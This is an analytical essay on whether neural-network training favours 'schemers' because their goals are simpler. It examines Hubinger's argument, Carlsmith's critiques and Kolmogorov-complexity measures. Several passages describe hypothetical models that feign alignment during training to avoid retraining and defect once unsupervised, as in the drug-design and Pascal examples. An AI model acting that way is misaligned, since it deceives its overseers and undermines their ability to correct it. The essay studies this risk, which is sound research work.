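# Which notion of complexity the simplicity argument for schemers requires

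## The argument that training favours schemers because their goals are simpler

The simplicity argument is that AI training favours schemers because it favours simple models, and a schemer's goal can be simpler than that of a model that pursues its trainers' intended goal for its own sake. A schemer is a model that performs well in training only as a means to some goal its trainers did not intend. Later critics work from the version of the argument that Evan Hubinger gave in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the edited transcript of a talk ("deceptive alignment" is another name for scheming).

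Hubinger thinks machine learning produces schemers by default. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) put the chance of a schemer at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed model that is aware of its own situation and somewhat more capable than humans. He gave the simplicity argument little independent weight in that estimate. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it is anywhere from very unlikely to plausible that a model will acquire an unwanted long-term goal, depending on how the model will be deployed and on its inductive biases. The simplicity argument is a claim about those biases.

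### Why behaviour in training cannot settle the matter

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, which start out random. Training feeds the network an example, scores its output, and nudges each weight in the direction that would have improved the score, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). After millions or billions of these nudges, the network does the task well, but nobody wrote the program it now runs, and people mostly can't read it. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, compares the process to hiring an employee rather than building a machine.

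The training score depends only on what the network does, so two networks that give the same output on every training example get the same score. Training still ends with only one of them, and whatever makes it pick one solution among several that fit the data equally well is called inductive bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a case where this bias mattered. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. "Get the coin" and "go to that spot" had earned identical scores throughout training, and the agent had learned the wrong one. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *You Are What You Eat* that networks with equal training performance can compute their outputs in quite different ways and so behave differently in new situations.

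Developers can easily fix the coin problem by moving the coin around during training. Hubinger accepts this, and assumes that developers will eventually train on tasks so varied, and with so many trick cases, that any model which does well must fully understand what they want. Such training removes models that have misunderstood the task, but not schemers, because they already understand it.

Cotra, who introduced the word "schemer" in this sense, explains the difficulty with a story. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, judging candidates only by a work trial. Some candidates are Saints, who want to help. Others are Sycophants, who want to please the child in the short run, or Schemers, who want control of the company for their own purposes. A competent Schemer does as well as a Saint on any trial the child devises.

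She also describes how training might produce such a model. Suppose a company trains a model to design drugs. Early on, learning more physics and chemistry nearly always leads to better drugs, so SGD may instil a drive to understand those subjects, if that is easier to find than a drive to please the trainers. Later the model learns enough to realise that it is in training and that its trainers wanted something else. They would retrain it if it pursued its own drive openly, so it designs drugs as helpfully as it can to keep that drive intact. It waits until nobody can correct it and it can pursue physics freely, for example by building particle colliders.

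An aligned model here is one that performs well in training because it pursues the specified goal (whatever the training process rewards) for its own sake. During training, the drug-designing schemer and its aligned counterpart produce the same drugs, so their trainers cannot tell them apart by watching what they do. Anyone who wants to predict which of them training will produce has to ask about inductive bias.

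### Hubinger's three-part model

Hubinger admits that the field knows little about inductive bias, and he considers two pictures of it. In the first, the order in which a network picks up its abilities matters a great deal, and two runs of the same training can produce very different models. In the second, training runs all converge on much the same solution, roughly the simplest one that fits the data. He argues that training favours schemers in both pictures, but only his argument for the second is about simplicity. He leaned slightly towards the second picture.

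He then sorts the models that perform perfectly in training into three classes, using an analogy he credits to Buck Shlegeris in which the Christian God looks for humans who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he already wants exactly what God wants. He represents "internally aligned" models, which have the specified goal written into them. Martin Luther wants to do what the Bible says and studies it to find out what that is. He represents "corrigibly aligned" models, which carry a pointer to where they can find out what their trainers want. Blaise Pascal would rather do mathematics but follows the Bible to avoid Hell, and he represents the schemers.

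Hubinger first compares how many ways there are to be each kind of model. There is one way to be Christ, and there are several ways to be Luther, because any copy of the Bible will do. There are enormously many ways to be Pascal, who can care about anything as long as he cares about it over the long term. Specifying some member of a larger class takes less precision, and Hubinger takes this as a first sign that schemers, the Pascals, are simpler to specify.

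The more careful version divides a model into parts. A world model represents facts about the environment, including the training process. An optimisation procedure works out which actions would bring about a given goal, given those facts. The third part is the goal itself. Writing C for complexity, the proposal is that

C(model) ≈ C(world model) + C(optimisation procedure) + C(goal).

Every model that does well on hard and varied tasks needs to know the same things about the world and needs much the same ability to plan. So Hubinger takes the world model and the optimisation procedure to be equally complex in all three classes. They cancel, which leaves

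C(aligned model) − C(schemer) ≈ C(aligned model's goal) − C(schemer's goal).

Hubinger then compares the simplest goal in each class, which he thinks is a fair approximation if training gives simpler models a higher probability. An internally aligned model must have the whole training objective specified inside it. A corrigibly aligned model needs only a pointer to that objective, but the pointer must pick out the right thing in every case that arises in training, which takes some detail. He gives the example of a duckling that learns to follow the first thing it sees, a short rule that fails if humans raise the duckling. A schemer needs only some long-term goal, such as making paperclips or stamps. The complexity of its goal is therefore "essentially fixed", whereas the goals of both aligned classes grow more complex as the training objective does. Once the objective is complex enough, the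 schemer's goal must be simpler than theirs.

An audience member objected that a schemer must store more, since it needs both its own goal and an account of the trainers' goal. Hubinger answered by distinguishing a network's weights from its activations, the temporary values it computes while running. He said the schemer uses its world model to work out each time what the trainers would like to see, instead of storing the specified goal as a goal. This takes extra computation but, he claims, does not require a longer description of the weights. He concedes that this makes schemers slower, and that a training process which favoured fast models would count against them. He doubts that developers will want such a process, because he expects models selected for speed to generalise badly.

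Carlsmith is not convinced that schemers and non-schemers are equally complex apart from their goals. A schemer has to reason about why high reward is useful and when it is safe to defect. This reasoning may need its own machinery, which may take up weights as well as time. That is more likely if a network's goals are a mix of habits and heuristics rather than a separate component. Hubinger does not think real models will divide so cleanly into three parts, and offers the division as a concrete picture to reason with. But the argument needs the division to subtract what the models share and compare only their goals, so it depends on the division more than Hubinger's description suggests.

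The argument also does not establish how large the difference is. Hubinger measured the aligned model's disadvantage in bits. If each extra bit of complexity halves a model's probability, ten extra bits make the aligned model about a thousand times less likely than the schemer, and he thought a modest intervention might overcome that. Overcoming 10,000 bits might require rebuilding the training process from scratch. He did not know which figure was closer to the truth.

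### The premises

Without the theology, the argument has three premises.

1. Among models that perform equally well in training, training selects the simpler.
2. Schemers and aligned models differ in simplicity only through their goals.
3. The simplest goal that makes a model a schemer is simpler than the simplest goal that makes a model aligned.

It follows that training selects schemers over aligned models.

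Whether a schemer's goal is simpler depends on the goal the trainers specify. Carlsmith observes that discussions of scheming tend to assume a specified goal such as "act in accordance with human values", which sounds complicated. But the specified goal might instead be "get gold coins on the episode", and a schemer's goal would then be little or no simpler. Hubinger and colleagues likewise argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that the case for deception requires a specified goal much more complex than the simplest long-term goal. They do not think accurate prediction, the goal of a language model's initial training, is complex enough.

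If training selects for simplicity strongly enough to favour schemers, it should also favour simple goals that have nothing to do with the training tasks. Suppose, as Carlsmith does for illustration, that the simplest long-term goal available to a model with a detailed picture of the world is to maximise hydrogen. Then training should tend to produce models with that goal, even if every task was about gold coins and hydrogen never came up. He finds this hard to believe. A defender could reply that goals prominent in training become simpler for the model to adopt, but this would help aligned models too, because no goal is more prominent in training than the specified one.

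### Coloured shapes

The evidence that networks tend towards some solutions over others that are equally good comes largely from simpler tasks, such as classifying images. Cotra asks the reader to imagine a set of objects called "thneebs", all red and all the same shape, and then to choose which of two new objects is a thneeb. One has the right shape but a different colour, and the other is red but has a different shape. Most people choose by shape, but Cotra reports that a neural network would usually choose by colour. Both rules fit the training images perfectly, so once SGD has found the colour rule, little in training pushes the network towards the shape rule.

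Hubinger borrows Cotra's example of the blue and red shapes. Early in his talk, he uses it to show why inductive bias has to decide between models that training cannot distinguish. At the end, he uses it as an analogy for his conclusion, guessing that SGD will find the schemer rather than the aligned model, just as it finds the colour detector rather than the shape detector. Cotra says that colour is "easier" for SGD to find, and adds, "We don't really know why", but Hubinger says that it is both simpler and easier. Adding "simpler" turns the example into evidence that training selects for simplicity, and through that premise into evidence about schemers.

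Researchers have turned the example into cue-choice experiments. A cue is a property of the input, such as colour or shape, from which a network can predict the correct label. Researchers train a network on images in which several cues predict the label equally well, then test it on images in which the cues disagree to see which one it has been using. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) found that networks favour a few cues over the rest, with colour well ahead of orientation, and attributed this to the favoured cues being less complex.

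Such networks classify images and have no goals in any interesting sense, so an agent that has to reach an object is a closer comparison. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents on mazes, building on an experiment by Di Langosco and colleagues in which an agent learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most agents went for the gem, as if colour were the goal. But when the experimenters replaced the red line with a green one, many agents went for the line. They were still responding to colour. A screen makes yellow from red and green light, and an agent receives the red and green values separately. Some agents had learned to find the line by its green value and others by its red value. The only difference between the agents' training runs was the random seed,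 which sets the initial weights and the mazes the agent trains on.

This result casts doubt on Hubinger's statement that networks "always" choose colour. It is also some evidence against the picture of training behind his simplicity argument, in which every run arrives at the same simplest solution. The evidence is limited because the mazes are tiny and the agents primitive. Still, it shows how easily an observer can attribute a network's choice to "colour" or "shape" when the network relied on a distinction no human would have thought to draw. Anyone who calls the winning cue simpler therefore has to specify the terms in which it is simpler.

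### What "simple" has to mean

The literature gives little help in deciding which notion of simplicity the argument needs. Carlsmith complains that discussions of scheming are "often problematically vague", both about which notion they use and about the sense in which SGD selects for it. Hubinger at one point defines simplicity as the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm a network runs, which is close to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Elsewhere he refers to the number of models in a class. Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters (that is, the weights) that a network uses for the algorithm. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues likewise mean fewer effective parameters when they warn that training may favour a simple misaligned solution over a complex aligned one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* uses a different notion, the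 complexity of a description given a good world model.

The argument's premises must all use the same notion of complexity. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, remark that discussion of "simplicity priors" has usually concerned the simplicity of a goal in isolation, not that of the whole configuration of weights involved in pursuing it. But SGD adjusts weights. Suppose it favours networks that use few weights on a task, and that "make paperclips" is a shorter phrase than "act in accordance with human values". It wouldn't follow that training favours schemers, because a network may need as many weights to pursue a goal that is short to write down as it does to pursue a long one. For the conclusion to follow, training must tend to keep some quantity small, and that same quantity must be smaller for the schemer's goal than for the aligned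 model's.

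## What the argument requires of a complexity measure

To carry the simplicity argument, a measure of complexity has to meet five requirements.

1. Training favours models for which the quantity is low.
2. Its definition makes no reference to the prior, the probability that a solution has before the training data come in.
3. It can differ between two models that behave identically in training.
4. It counts only what a goal adds to a world model that both models share.
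5. A gap of a given size corresponds to a preference of a definite strength.

### Training has to favour low values

A defender of the simplicity argument needs some reason to think that training keeps the chosen measure of complexity low. SGD has no tendency to produce goals with short names, for example, so the fact that "hydrogen" has fewer letters than "human values" doesn't help predict which goal a model will learn.

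In *Simplicity arguments*, a section of his report, Carlsmith gives two possible reasons why SGD might favor simplicity. The first, which he finds more convincing, is that an algorithm that needs fewer weights leaves more of them free for other jobs, and a network that does those jobs better gets a higher score. The second is that networks with random weights compute simple functions more often than complicated ones, as experiments by Mingard and colleagues suggest. If SGD ends up roughly where one would by drawing random networks and keeping those that fit the data, it would share that bias. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* cites evidence from the same group that SGD and this kind of random sampling find a given solution with fairly similar probabilities.

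Neither reason is about goals in particular, and a third explanation of the bias applies poorly to goals. Simple patterns are common in the world, so a learning method that prefers simple hypotheses will tend to predict correctly. That would explain why successful networks have simple beliefs. But unless some form of moral realism is true, there is no correct goal for a simple goal to approximate. Carlsmith says that if SGD preferred simple goals for this reason, it would be like a person who thinks there are no moral facts but still prefers a simple morality, because simple theories tend to be right on subjects where there are facts.

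Schemers may also do worse on some quantities that training seems to keep low. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, which attacks several arguments for scheming, Belrose and Pope (2024) point out that neural networks are biased towards low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little when their inputs change. A schemer has to switch from good behaviour to open defection in response to subtle signs that it is no longer supervised. They make this point in two sentences and do not estimate how much the bias would disadvantage a schemer. An aligned model must also react sharply to small differences, such as the word "not" in an instruction, so the schemer's added disadvantage could be modest. Still, researchers have studied this bias in networks, and it doesn't obviously favour schemers.

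### The definition cannot mention the prior

Carlsmith illustrates the danger with a murder in a town of a thousand people, each equally likely to be the murderer. "The murderer is a man" has a probability of about one half, so establishing it takes one bit of evidence, which is the amount that halves the number of possibilities. If "The murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" fits 125 people, it has a probability of one eighth and needs three bits. Calling the first hypothesis simpler for this reason would mean only that it was more probable to begin with, which Carlsmith calls trivial simplicity. Occam's razor instead claims that hypotheses which are simple by some independent standard are more probable, and that claim could be false.

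Under trivial simplicity, "simpler" means "more likely to be selected by training", so the premise that training selects the simpler model is true by definition. The premise that schemers have simpler goals then just means that training is more likely to produce schemers, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. Facts about the goals themselves, such as how briefly a paperclip can be described, would no longer count as evidence for that premise.

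Description length can become trivial simplicity without anybody noticing. In a language designed for efficiency, likely hypotheses get short descriptions. The ideal description of something with probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits long, or three bits for a probability of one eighth. A shorter description in such a language guarantees a higher probability, but working out the description's length requires already knowing the probability. Belrose and Pope conclude that on this definition "simplicity is simply another word for likelihood", and that intuitions about which goals seem simple lose their force.

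This objection doesn't touch a measure that somebody fixes in advance. Carlsmith mentions experiments that used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which depends on how much repetition a string contains. The experimenters wrote down a function's outputs as a string, calculated its Lempel-Ziv complexity, and separately found how often random weights produced that function. Functions with low complexity came up more often. They might not have, so the result is informative in a way that trivial simplicity never could be. (Carlsmith is less impressed by the Levin bound, a theorem that Mingard uses to explain such results, because he suspects that it holds for any prior whatever.)

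### Identical behaviour must not force identical scores

The argument compares models that give the same outputs throughout training. A complexity measure that depends only on those outputs has the same value for the schemer and the aligned model, so a bias toward simplicity in training would not favor either.

Lempel-Ziv complexity gives the two models the same score if it is applied only to their outputs on the training examples, because those outputs are the same string. It can give them different scores if it is applied to their outputs on every possible input, since the strings differ wherever the schemer would take an opportunity to defect. Hubinger seems to have seen the problem. When asked in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* what he meant by "model space", he said he usually meant either the space of weights or the space of functions over all inputs, not only over the training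 data.

Either choice satisfies the requirement, but the two are not equivalent, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. Two networks could therefore use different numbers of weights even if they would behave identically in every situation. Belrose and Pope would deny that such networks could have different goals, because they take a goal to be a way of summarising behaviour, including behaviour in situations that never arise. Even by that definition, a schemer and an aligned model have different goals, because they would act differently if they got the chance to take over.

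### Only what the goal adds

Hubinger's subtraction removes everything the two models have in common. Suppose a network needs 900 bits to represent human values and 100 bits to represent hydrogen, and compare a schemer whose goal is hydrogen with an aligned model whose goal is human values. The schemer has to represent human values to pass for aligned, and the aligned model has to represent hydrogen to do chemistry. Each therefore uses 1,000 bits to store both concepts, and they differ only in which concept serves as the goal. If it takes 12 bits to make human values the goal and 9 bits to make hydrogen the goal, the schemer's advantage is 3 bits. A measure that compared the 900 bits with the 100, without subtracting the shared concepts, would wrongly give the schemer an advantage of 800 bits.

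The relevant quantity is C(goal | world model), the complexity of the goal for a network that already has the world model. Carlsmith adds that schemers are the last models one should expect to lack concepts such as honesty and reward, because they need them to play along with training. A measure that doesn't condition on the world model counts the aligned model's knowledge of these concepts as extra complexity, even though the schemer has the same knowledge.

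The subtraction is legitimate only if the two models are otherwise the same. Belrose and Pope parody the argument with a case where they aren't. A network overfits when it memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Outside the training set, an overfitting network can do something very simple, such as give the same answer every time, while a network that generalises has to respond to new inputs in complicated ways. By the parody's reasoning, overfitting is therefore simpler, so SGD will prefer it. Since networks usually do generalise, Belrose and Pope reject this form of argument altogether.

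That goes too far, because the parody counts only what the networks do on new inputs and leaves out how they handle the training inputs. An overfitting network has to store a table of the training answers, while a network that generalises doesn't need one because its rule covers both old and new inputs. Once we count the table, overfitting no longer looks simple. The same reply doesn't work against Hubinger's argument if schemers and aligned models differ only in their goals. But the parody shows how badly comparing only their goals can mislead us when the models differ in other ways.

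Belrose and Pope's deeper objection is that a trained network may contain no separate goal to measure. They argue that a network that kept its goal apart from the machinery for pursuing it would have to store information useful only for goals it doesn't have, and would lose the efficiency of specialising. They also imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each plan is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest score. Given enough plans, it might select one where the staff clean the operating theatre forever and never operate, but it would not blackmail the hospital's administrators to prevent lawsuits. Counting the bits in the classifier would give the size of a component, not of anything the system as a whole pursues. If advanced networks are like this, no measure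 can meet the requirement, and the simplicity argument doesn't apply to them.

### Turning a gap into a preference

The literature contains two ways to convert the difference in complexity between two goals into how much more likely one model is than the other. They give very different answers, so even a perfect measurement of the difference would not settle the relative likelihood of the models.

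Under Hubinger's rule that each extra bit halves a model's probability, a solution *k* bits long has a prior probability proportional to 2^−k. The schemer and the aligned model both fit the training data perfectly, so the data raise the probability of both by the same factor. The odds between them stay where the prior put them:

P(schemer) / P(aligned model) = 2^(k of aligned model − k of schemer).

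The exponent is the gap in bits, which *How likely is deceptive alignment?* describes as how far developers are "underwater". The size of the network isn't part of the exponent.

Carlsmith declines to assume that probability depends on simplicity in this way. He prefers an account on which a simpler goal helps because it frees weights for other work, and how much that helps depends on how many weights the network has. Ten more weights might make a real difference to a network of a hundred weights, but hardly any to a network of a trillion. On this account, the gap therefore counts as a share of the network's total capacity. The table applies both conversions to a model with a trillion weights and, following Carlsmith's rough practice, treats one bit as one weight.

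| Gap between the goals | Odds if each bit halves the probability | Share of a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 to 1 | 1 in a trillion |
| 10 bits | 1,024 to 1 | 1 in 100 billion |
| 10,000 bits | about 10^3,010 to 1 | 1 in 100 million |
| 10 billion bits | about 10^3,010,000,000 to 1 | 1 in 100 |

At a gap of 10 bits, the first conversion nearly rules out the aligned model in favour of the schemer. Under the second, the schemer gains a hundred-billionth of the network's capacity, and the random noise in SGD would presumably swamp any effect on its score. The gap matters under both conversions only if it is near the bottom of the table, and Carlsmith's estimates are far smaller than that.

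Whether to express a simplicity gap in odds or in shares depends on why training favours simplicity. Odds are the natural choice if SGD inherits a bias towards simple functions from its random initial weights, and shares are if the reason is that spare weights are useful. The evidence for odds is weaker than the formula suggests. Finding that simpler functions are more probable under random weights doesn't show that a function's probability halves with each extra bit. The Levin bound contains the factor 2^−k, but it gives only an upper limit on a function's probability, up to a constant that nobody has determined for a real network. It therefore can't fix the odds between two solutions whose lengths differ by ten bits.

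### The simplest goal and the sum of all goals

The argument's third premise compares the simplest goal among schemers with the simplest goal among aligned models. This is easy to confuse with a comparison between all schemers and all aligned models.

The probability that training produces a schemer depends on how many schemer goals there are as well as how simple each one is. Suppose each additional bit in a goal's length halves its probability. If there are 1,000 schemer goals, each 20 bits long, and a single aligned goal of 12 bits, the aligned goal is 256 times likelier than any one schemer goal. But 1,000 × 2^−20 is about four times 2^−12, so training would produce a schemer about four times as often as an aligned model. If instead there is one schemer goal of 10 bits and a hundred aligned goals of 12 bits each, the schemer goal is the simplest, but training is 25 times likelier to produce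 an aligned model.

In the first case, the simplicity argument fails because its third premise is false. The counting argument, on which a schemer is likely because so many different goals would make a model one, still leads to the right answer. Hubinger uses both arguments and treats the simplest member of each class as representative of the whole class. This works under his prior if the number of available goals grows slowly enough with their length. If the number doubles with every extra bit, the longer goals have as much total weight as the shorter ones, and the simplest goal is a poor guide to its class.

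A large number of goals can also help schemers without any adding up. As Carlsmith points out, the wider the range of goals SGD can select from, the more likely it is to find a very simple one. This is a proper simplicity argument, and it works on either conversion. It doesn't work in the example of the 1,000 goals, because the extra goals are all equally long.

Most of Belrose and Pope's essay criticises the counting argument. They show that the same reasoning implies that neural networks can't generalise. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible sums, and the number of functions that get those 992 right has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to most other sums, yet the trained network did well on sums it had never seen. Networks can also represent functions that fail to generalise.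 Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on their training data and no better than chance on anything else.

Hubinger replied, in the discussion beneath the essay, that this counts the wrong things. He wrote that the arguments he likes had always been about parameterisations, not functions. A function is a complete assignment of outputs to inputs, while a parameterisation is one setting of the weights (or one program) that computes it. He illustrated the mistake with a set of points that lie on a line. There are a great many ways to compute the line, since anyone can take the shortest program for it and add useless material. The mistake is to count all of these as one way to learn the line, while counting a great many ways to memorise the points because a network that memorises them can give any outputs elsewhere.

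Suppose every program is 1,000 bits long, a program for the line uses 100 of them, and a program that memorises the points uses 600 for its table. The other 900 bits of a program for the line can take any values, so 2^900 programs compute the line. The other 400 bits of a memorising program determine what it does elsewhere, so there are up to 2^400 different memorising functions and only one line. But the programs for the line outnumber all the memorising programs together by 2^500 to 1. A solution that needs *k* bits takes up a fraction 2^−k of all the programs, which is the prior behind Hubinger's odds. Counting parameterisations therefore doesn't predict that networks overfit, and to that extent his reply succeeds.

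A network's neurons can swap places, along with their connections, without changing what it computes, so even one function has a vast number of parameterisations. Hubinger's critics asked how this fitted with his statement that there is essentially only one Christ. He answered that he had been explaining the idea at a high level in a talk. One of the essay's authors objected instead to the word "counting". On this view, the correct calculation would weight each parameter setting by its probability under the distribution that networks start from, which requires no counting.

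Steven Byrnes, another commenter, argued that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. "The goal is" makes a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness", and if a program stops there, whatever happens to be next in memory will serve as its goal. In the example with 1,000 goals of 20 bits, leaving the choice of goal open saves about 10 of the 20 bits. The class then takes about 10 bits to specify, compared with 12 for the aligned goal, and the 2-bit difference again gives odds of 4 to 1.

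The arithmetic is right, but the 10 bits specify a class of goals. Any particular schemer that training produces still has one particular goal, which takes 20 bits to specify. Carlsmith suspects that people who call schemers' goals simple often mean only that SGD needs less work to reach one of them. He compares this with calling a gas simpler when its molecules are spread evenly through a box than when they are all in one corner, because the even spread is easier to bring about. This sense of "simple" is again close to trivial simplicity, and using it restates the counting argument in the terms of the simplicity argument.

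The simplicity argument also inherits the counting argument's main difficulty: the answer depends on what one counts. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random within the circle. The probabilities differ because "random" has no definite meaning until one specifies how the chord is chosen.

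For a neural network, that process is random initial weights followed by SGD. Hubinger agrees that it would be best to count over a network's actual parameters, but he doesn't think anyone understands them well enough to do it effectively. So he usually falls back on whichever realistic prior he can reason about, such as a prior over circuits or a speed prior. A speed prior favours solutions that need little computation, so he concedes that it would count against schemers.

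## Kolmogorov complexity: the length of the shortest program

When Hubinger replied to *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* in the comments beneath it, he reasoned with a prior that favours short programs. The measure behind that prior is Kolmogorov complexity. For a string of symbols *x*, it is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a universal machine *U* print *x* and stop:

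K_U(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }.

A universal machine is an idealised computer that can run any program, so choosing *U* is much like choosing a programming language. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because a program much shorter than the record can almost never print it.

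A different machine gives different lengths, but only within limits. Suppose *V* is another universal machine. Somebody can write an interpreter for *V* in *U*'s language and put it in front of any program for *V*, and *U* will then print whatever *V* would have printed. K_U(x) therefore exceeds K_V(x) by at most the length of the interpreter. The same holds the other way round, so

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c,

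where the constant *c* depends on the two machines but not on *x*. This result, the invariance theorem, is why many discussions never specify the machine. If a string's complexity is a billion bits, a few thousand bits either way make little difference.

No program can compute K. If one could, a short program could go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first whose complexity is above a million bits. But by definition, no program of under a million bits can print that string.

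We can still put an upper limit on K. A compressed file together with the code that unpacks it is a program for the original, so K is at most their combined length. A short program is therefore enough to prove that a goal is simple. Lower limits are much harder to get. Carlsmith points out that if nobody can tell whether some program ever halts, that program might be the shortest one for the string. The simplicity argument requires the aligned model's goal to be complex, and proving that means ruling out every shorter program.

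### Conditional complexity and the shared world model

The conditional complexity K(*x* | *y*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* when given *y* as input. If *y* already contains *x*, the program only has to specify where *x* is in *y*.

Let *w* stand for everything that a schemer and an aligned model share, namely the world model and the optimisation procedure, and let *g* be a goal. The chain rule for Kolmogorov complexity is

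K(w, g) = K(w) + K(g | w), up to small terms.

One way to print the pair is to print *w* first and then use it to help print *g*. The rule adds that no other way is much shorter. Now write *a* for the aligned model's goal and *s* for the schemer's, and subtract:

K(w, a) − K(w, s) ≈ K(a | w) − K(s | w).

K(w) appears in both totals and cancels, which makes Hubinger's subtraction precise. His formula added the complexity of the goal on its own, but it should have added the goal's complexity given the world model.

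The "small terms" are small only compared with *w*. They can grow with the logarithm of K(w), which is about 40 for a world model of a trillion bits. Hubinger's optimistic case was a gap of ten bits between the goals, so the error in the formula could be four times the gap. A stricter version of the rule supplies the number K(w) along with *w* and reduces the error to a constant, but the constant depends on the machine.

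The chain rule also assumes that *w* and *g* are given as two separate strings. It gives no reason to think that a trained network contains such a pair.

### Rewriting a network as code

Applying K to a network requires choosing a string to represent it. The file of weights is a poor choice because much of it is noise left over from the random initial values, and the shortest program would have to reproduce that noise. Another choice is a table of the network's output for every possible input, which gives the same score to all networks that compute the same function.

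Hubinger applies Kolmogorov complexity to the algorithm that the network runs. Carlsmith calls the resulting measure "re-writing simplicity". It is the length of the code we would get by rewriting what a large, messy network does to perform some task in a language such as Python.

Rewriting a network as a Python program works well if what the network does has a compact description. A network that adds numbers by carrying digits becomes a few lines of code. But if a network's skill consists of millions of loosely related heuristics, the shortest program might be a list of all its weights, followed by the code that multiplies them together. Carlsmith notes that the proposal assumes the rewriting does more than reproduce the network, and he finds it an interesting question how well simplicity arguments would hold up without that assumption. They would at least lose their easiest step, which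 is to replace the line that specifies the goal with a shorter one, because a list of weights has no such line.

### When the constant is larger than the gap

The constant in the invariance theorem is negligible for a string a trillion bits long. But once the shared world model cancels out of the comparison, specifying each goal may take only a few more bits, and the constant can then determine which goal counts as simpler.

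Take the earlier example, in which it costs 12 bits to make human values a model's goal and 9 bits to make hydrogen its goal. Let those be the lengths on a machine *U* that has the world model as input. Now build a machine *V* that starts by reading one bit. If the bit is 1, *V* prints the human-values goal and stops. If the bit is 0, *V* hands the rest of the program to *U*. *V* can run everything that *U* can, so it is also universal. The lengths are now:

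| Goal | Length on *U* | Length on *V* |
|---|---|---|
| Human values | 12 bits | 1 bit |
| Hydrogen | 9 bits | 10 bits |
| Any other goal that takes *n* bits on *U* | *n* bits | *n* + 1 bits |

If each additional bit halves a model's probability, the schemer is 8 times as likely as the aligned model under *U*, but the aligned model is 512 times as likely as the schemer under *V*. Both results are consistent with the invariance theorem.

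*V* is obviously rigged, and a defender of the argument could insist on a natural machine. But ordinary programming languages aren't neutral either, since each has short commands for whatever its designers expected people to need. A change of machine is certain to preserve the ranking of two goals only if their complexities differ by more than twice the constant. An interpreter for a practical language is at least thousands of bits long, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the ranking when the difference is ten bits, and it may not when the difference is 10,000. The actual shift between two reasonable machines could be much smaller than the theorem allows, but nobody has shown that it is.

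Carlsmith suspects that many discussions rely on what he calls simplicity realism, the view that simplicity is an objective property that every programming language measures imperfectly. He grants that different measures often seem to agree, but he doesn't want to assume simplicity realism. He also says he is unsure when the constants matter to the case for schemers. The example suggests that they matter whenever the gap is small.

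In his comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Hubinger answers that we should choose the machine to fit what we know about training. Machine learning generalises well, so the machine's short programs should too, and its prior should be as close as possible to that of real training. This is sensible, but it moves K closer to trivial simplicity. If we choose the machine because it gives short programs to the solutions that networks tend to learn, then a solution's low K partly reflects networks' tendency to learn it.

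Fitting the machine to tasks that researchers understand, then using it to predict goals, would do little to avoid the circle. *U* and *V* differ by exactly one bit on every string except the human-values goal, so results from any number of image classifiers or adding networks would hardly favour one machine over the other, even though the two make opposite predictions about schemers.

### A bound on what random networks compute

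The best reason to think that K is relevant to real networks is a bound on how likely random weights are to produce a given function. If a short piece of code describes how to draw random weights and run the network, then in principle that code is enough to compute the probability of every function and give each one a label, with the shortest labels going to the most probable functions. A function with probability *p* gets a label about −log₂ *p* bits long. The code and the label together make a program for the function, so K(f) can't be much more than the sum of their lengths. Rearranging gives an upper limit on the probability, which halves with each additional bit of K(f).

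Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a usable version for maps from inputs to outputs in general. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, applied it to the map from a network's weights to the function it computes. If P(f) is the probability that random weights compute the function *f*, then

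P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b).

K̃ is a computable stand-in for K, and *a* and *b* are numbers that depend on the map but not on the function.

The bound requires the map to be simple compared with its outputs, and the inputs to come from a uniform distribution or another that is easy to describe. Many inputs must also lead to the same output, as happens with settings of the weights. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*, a later paper on the same phenomenon, adds that there should be many possible outputs.

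Even when these conditions hold, the bound does not establish that a map is biased, because a map that made every function equally likely would also satisfy it. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that any bias will follow the formula. Experiments are needed to determine whether networks have this bias.

The formula also doesn't imply that simple functions are probable. It rules out functions that are both complex and probable, but a simple function can have almost any probability. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* examines outputs whose probability is far below the limit. These outputs come from unusually simple inputs, and since most inputs are complex, their total probability is small. An output drawn at random will therefore usually have a probability close to the limit. But the simplicity argument compares a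 particular schemer with a particular aligned model, not goals drawn at random, and either of the two could be far below the limit.

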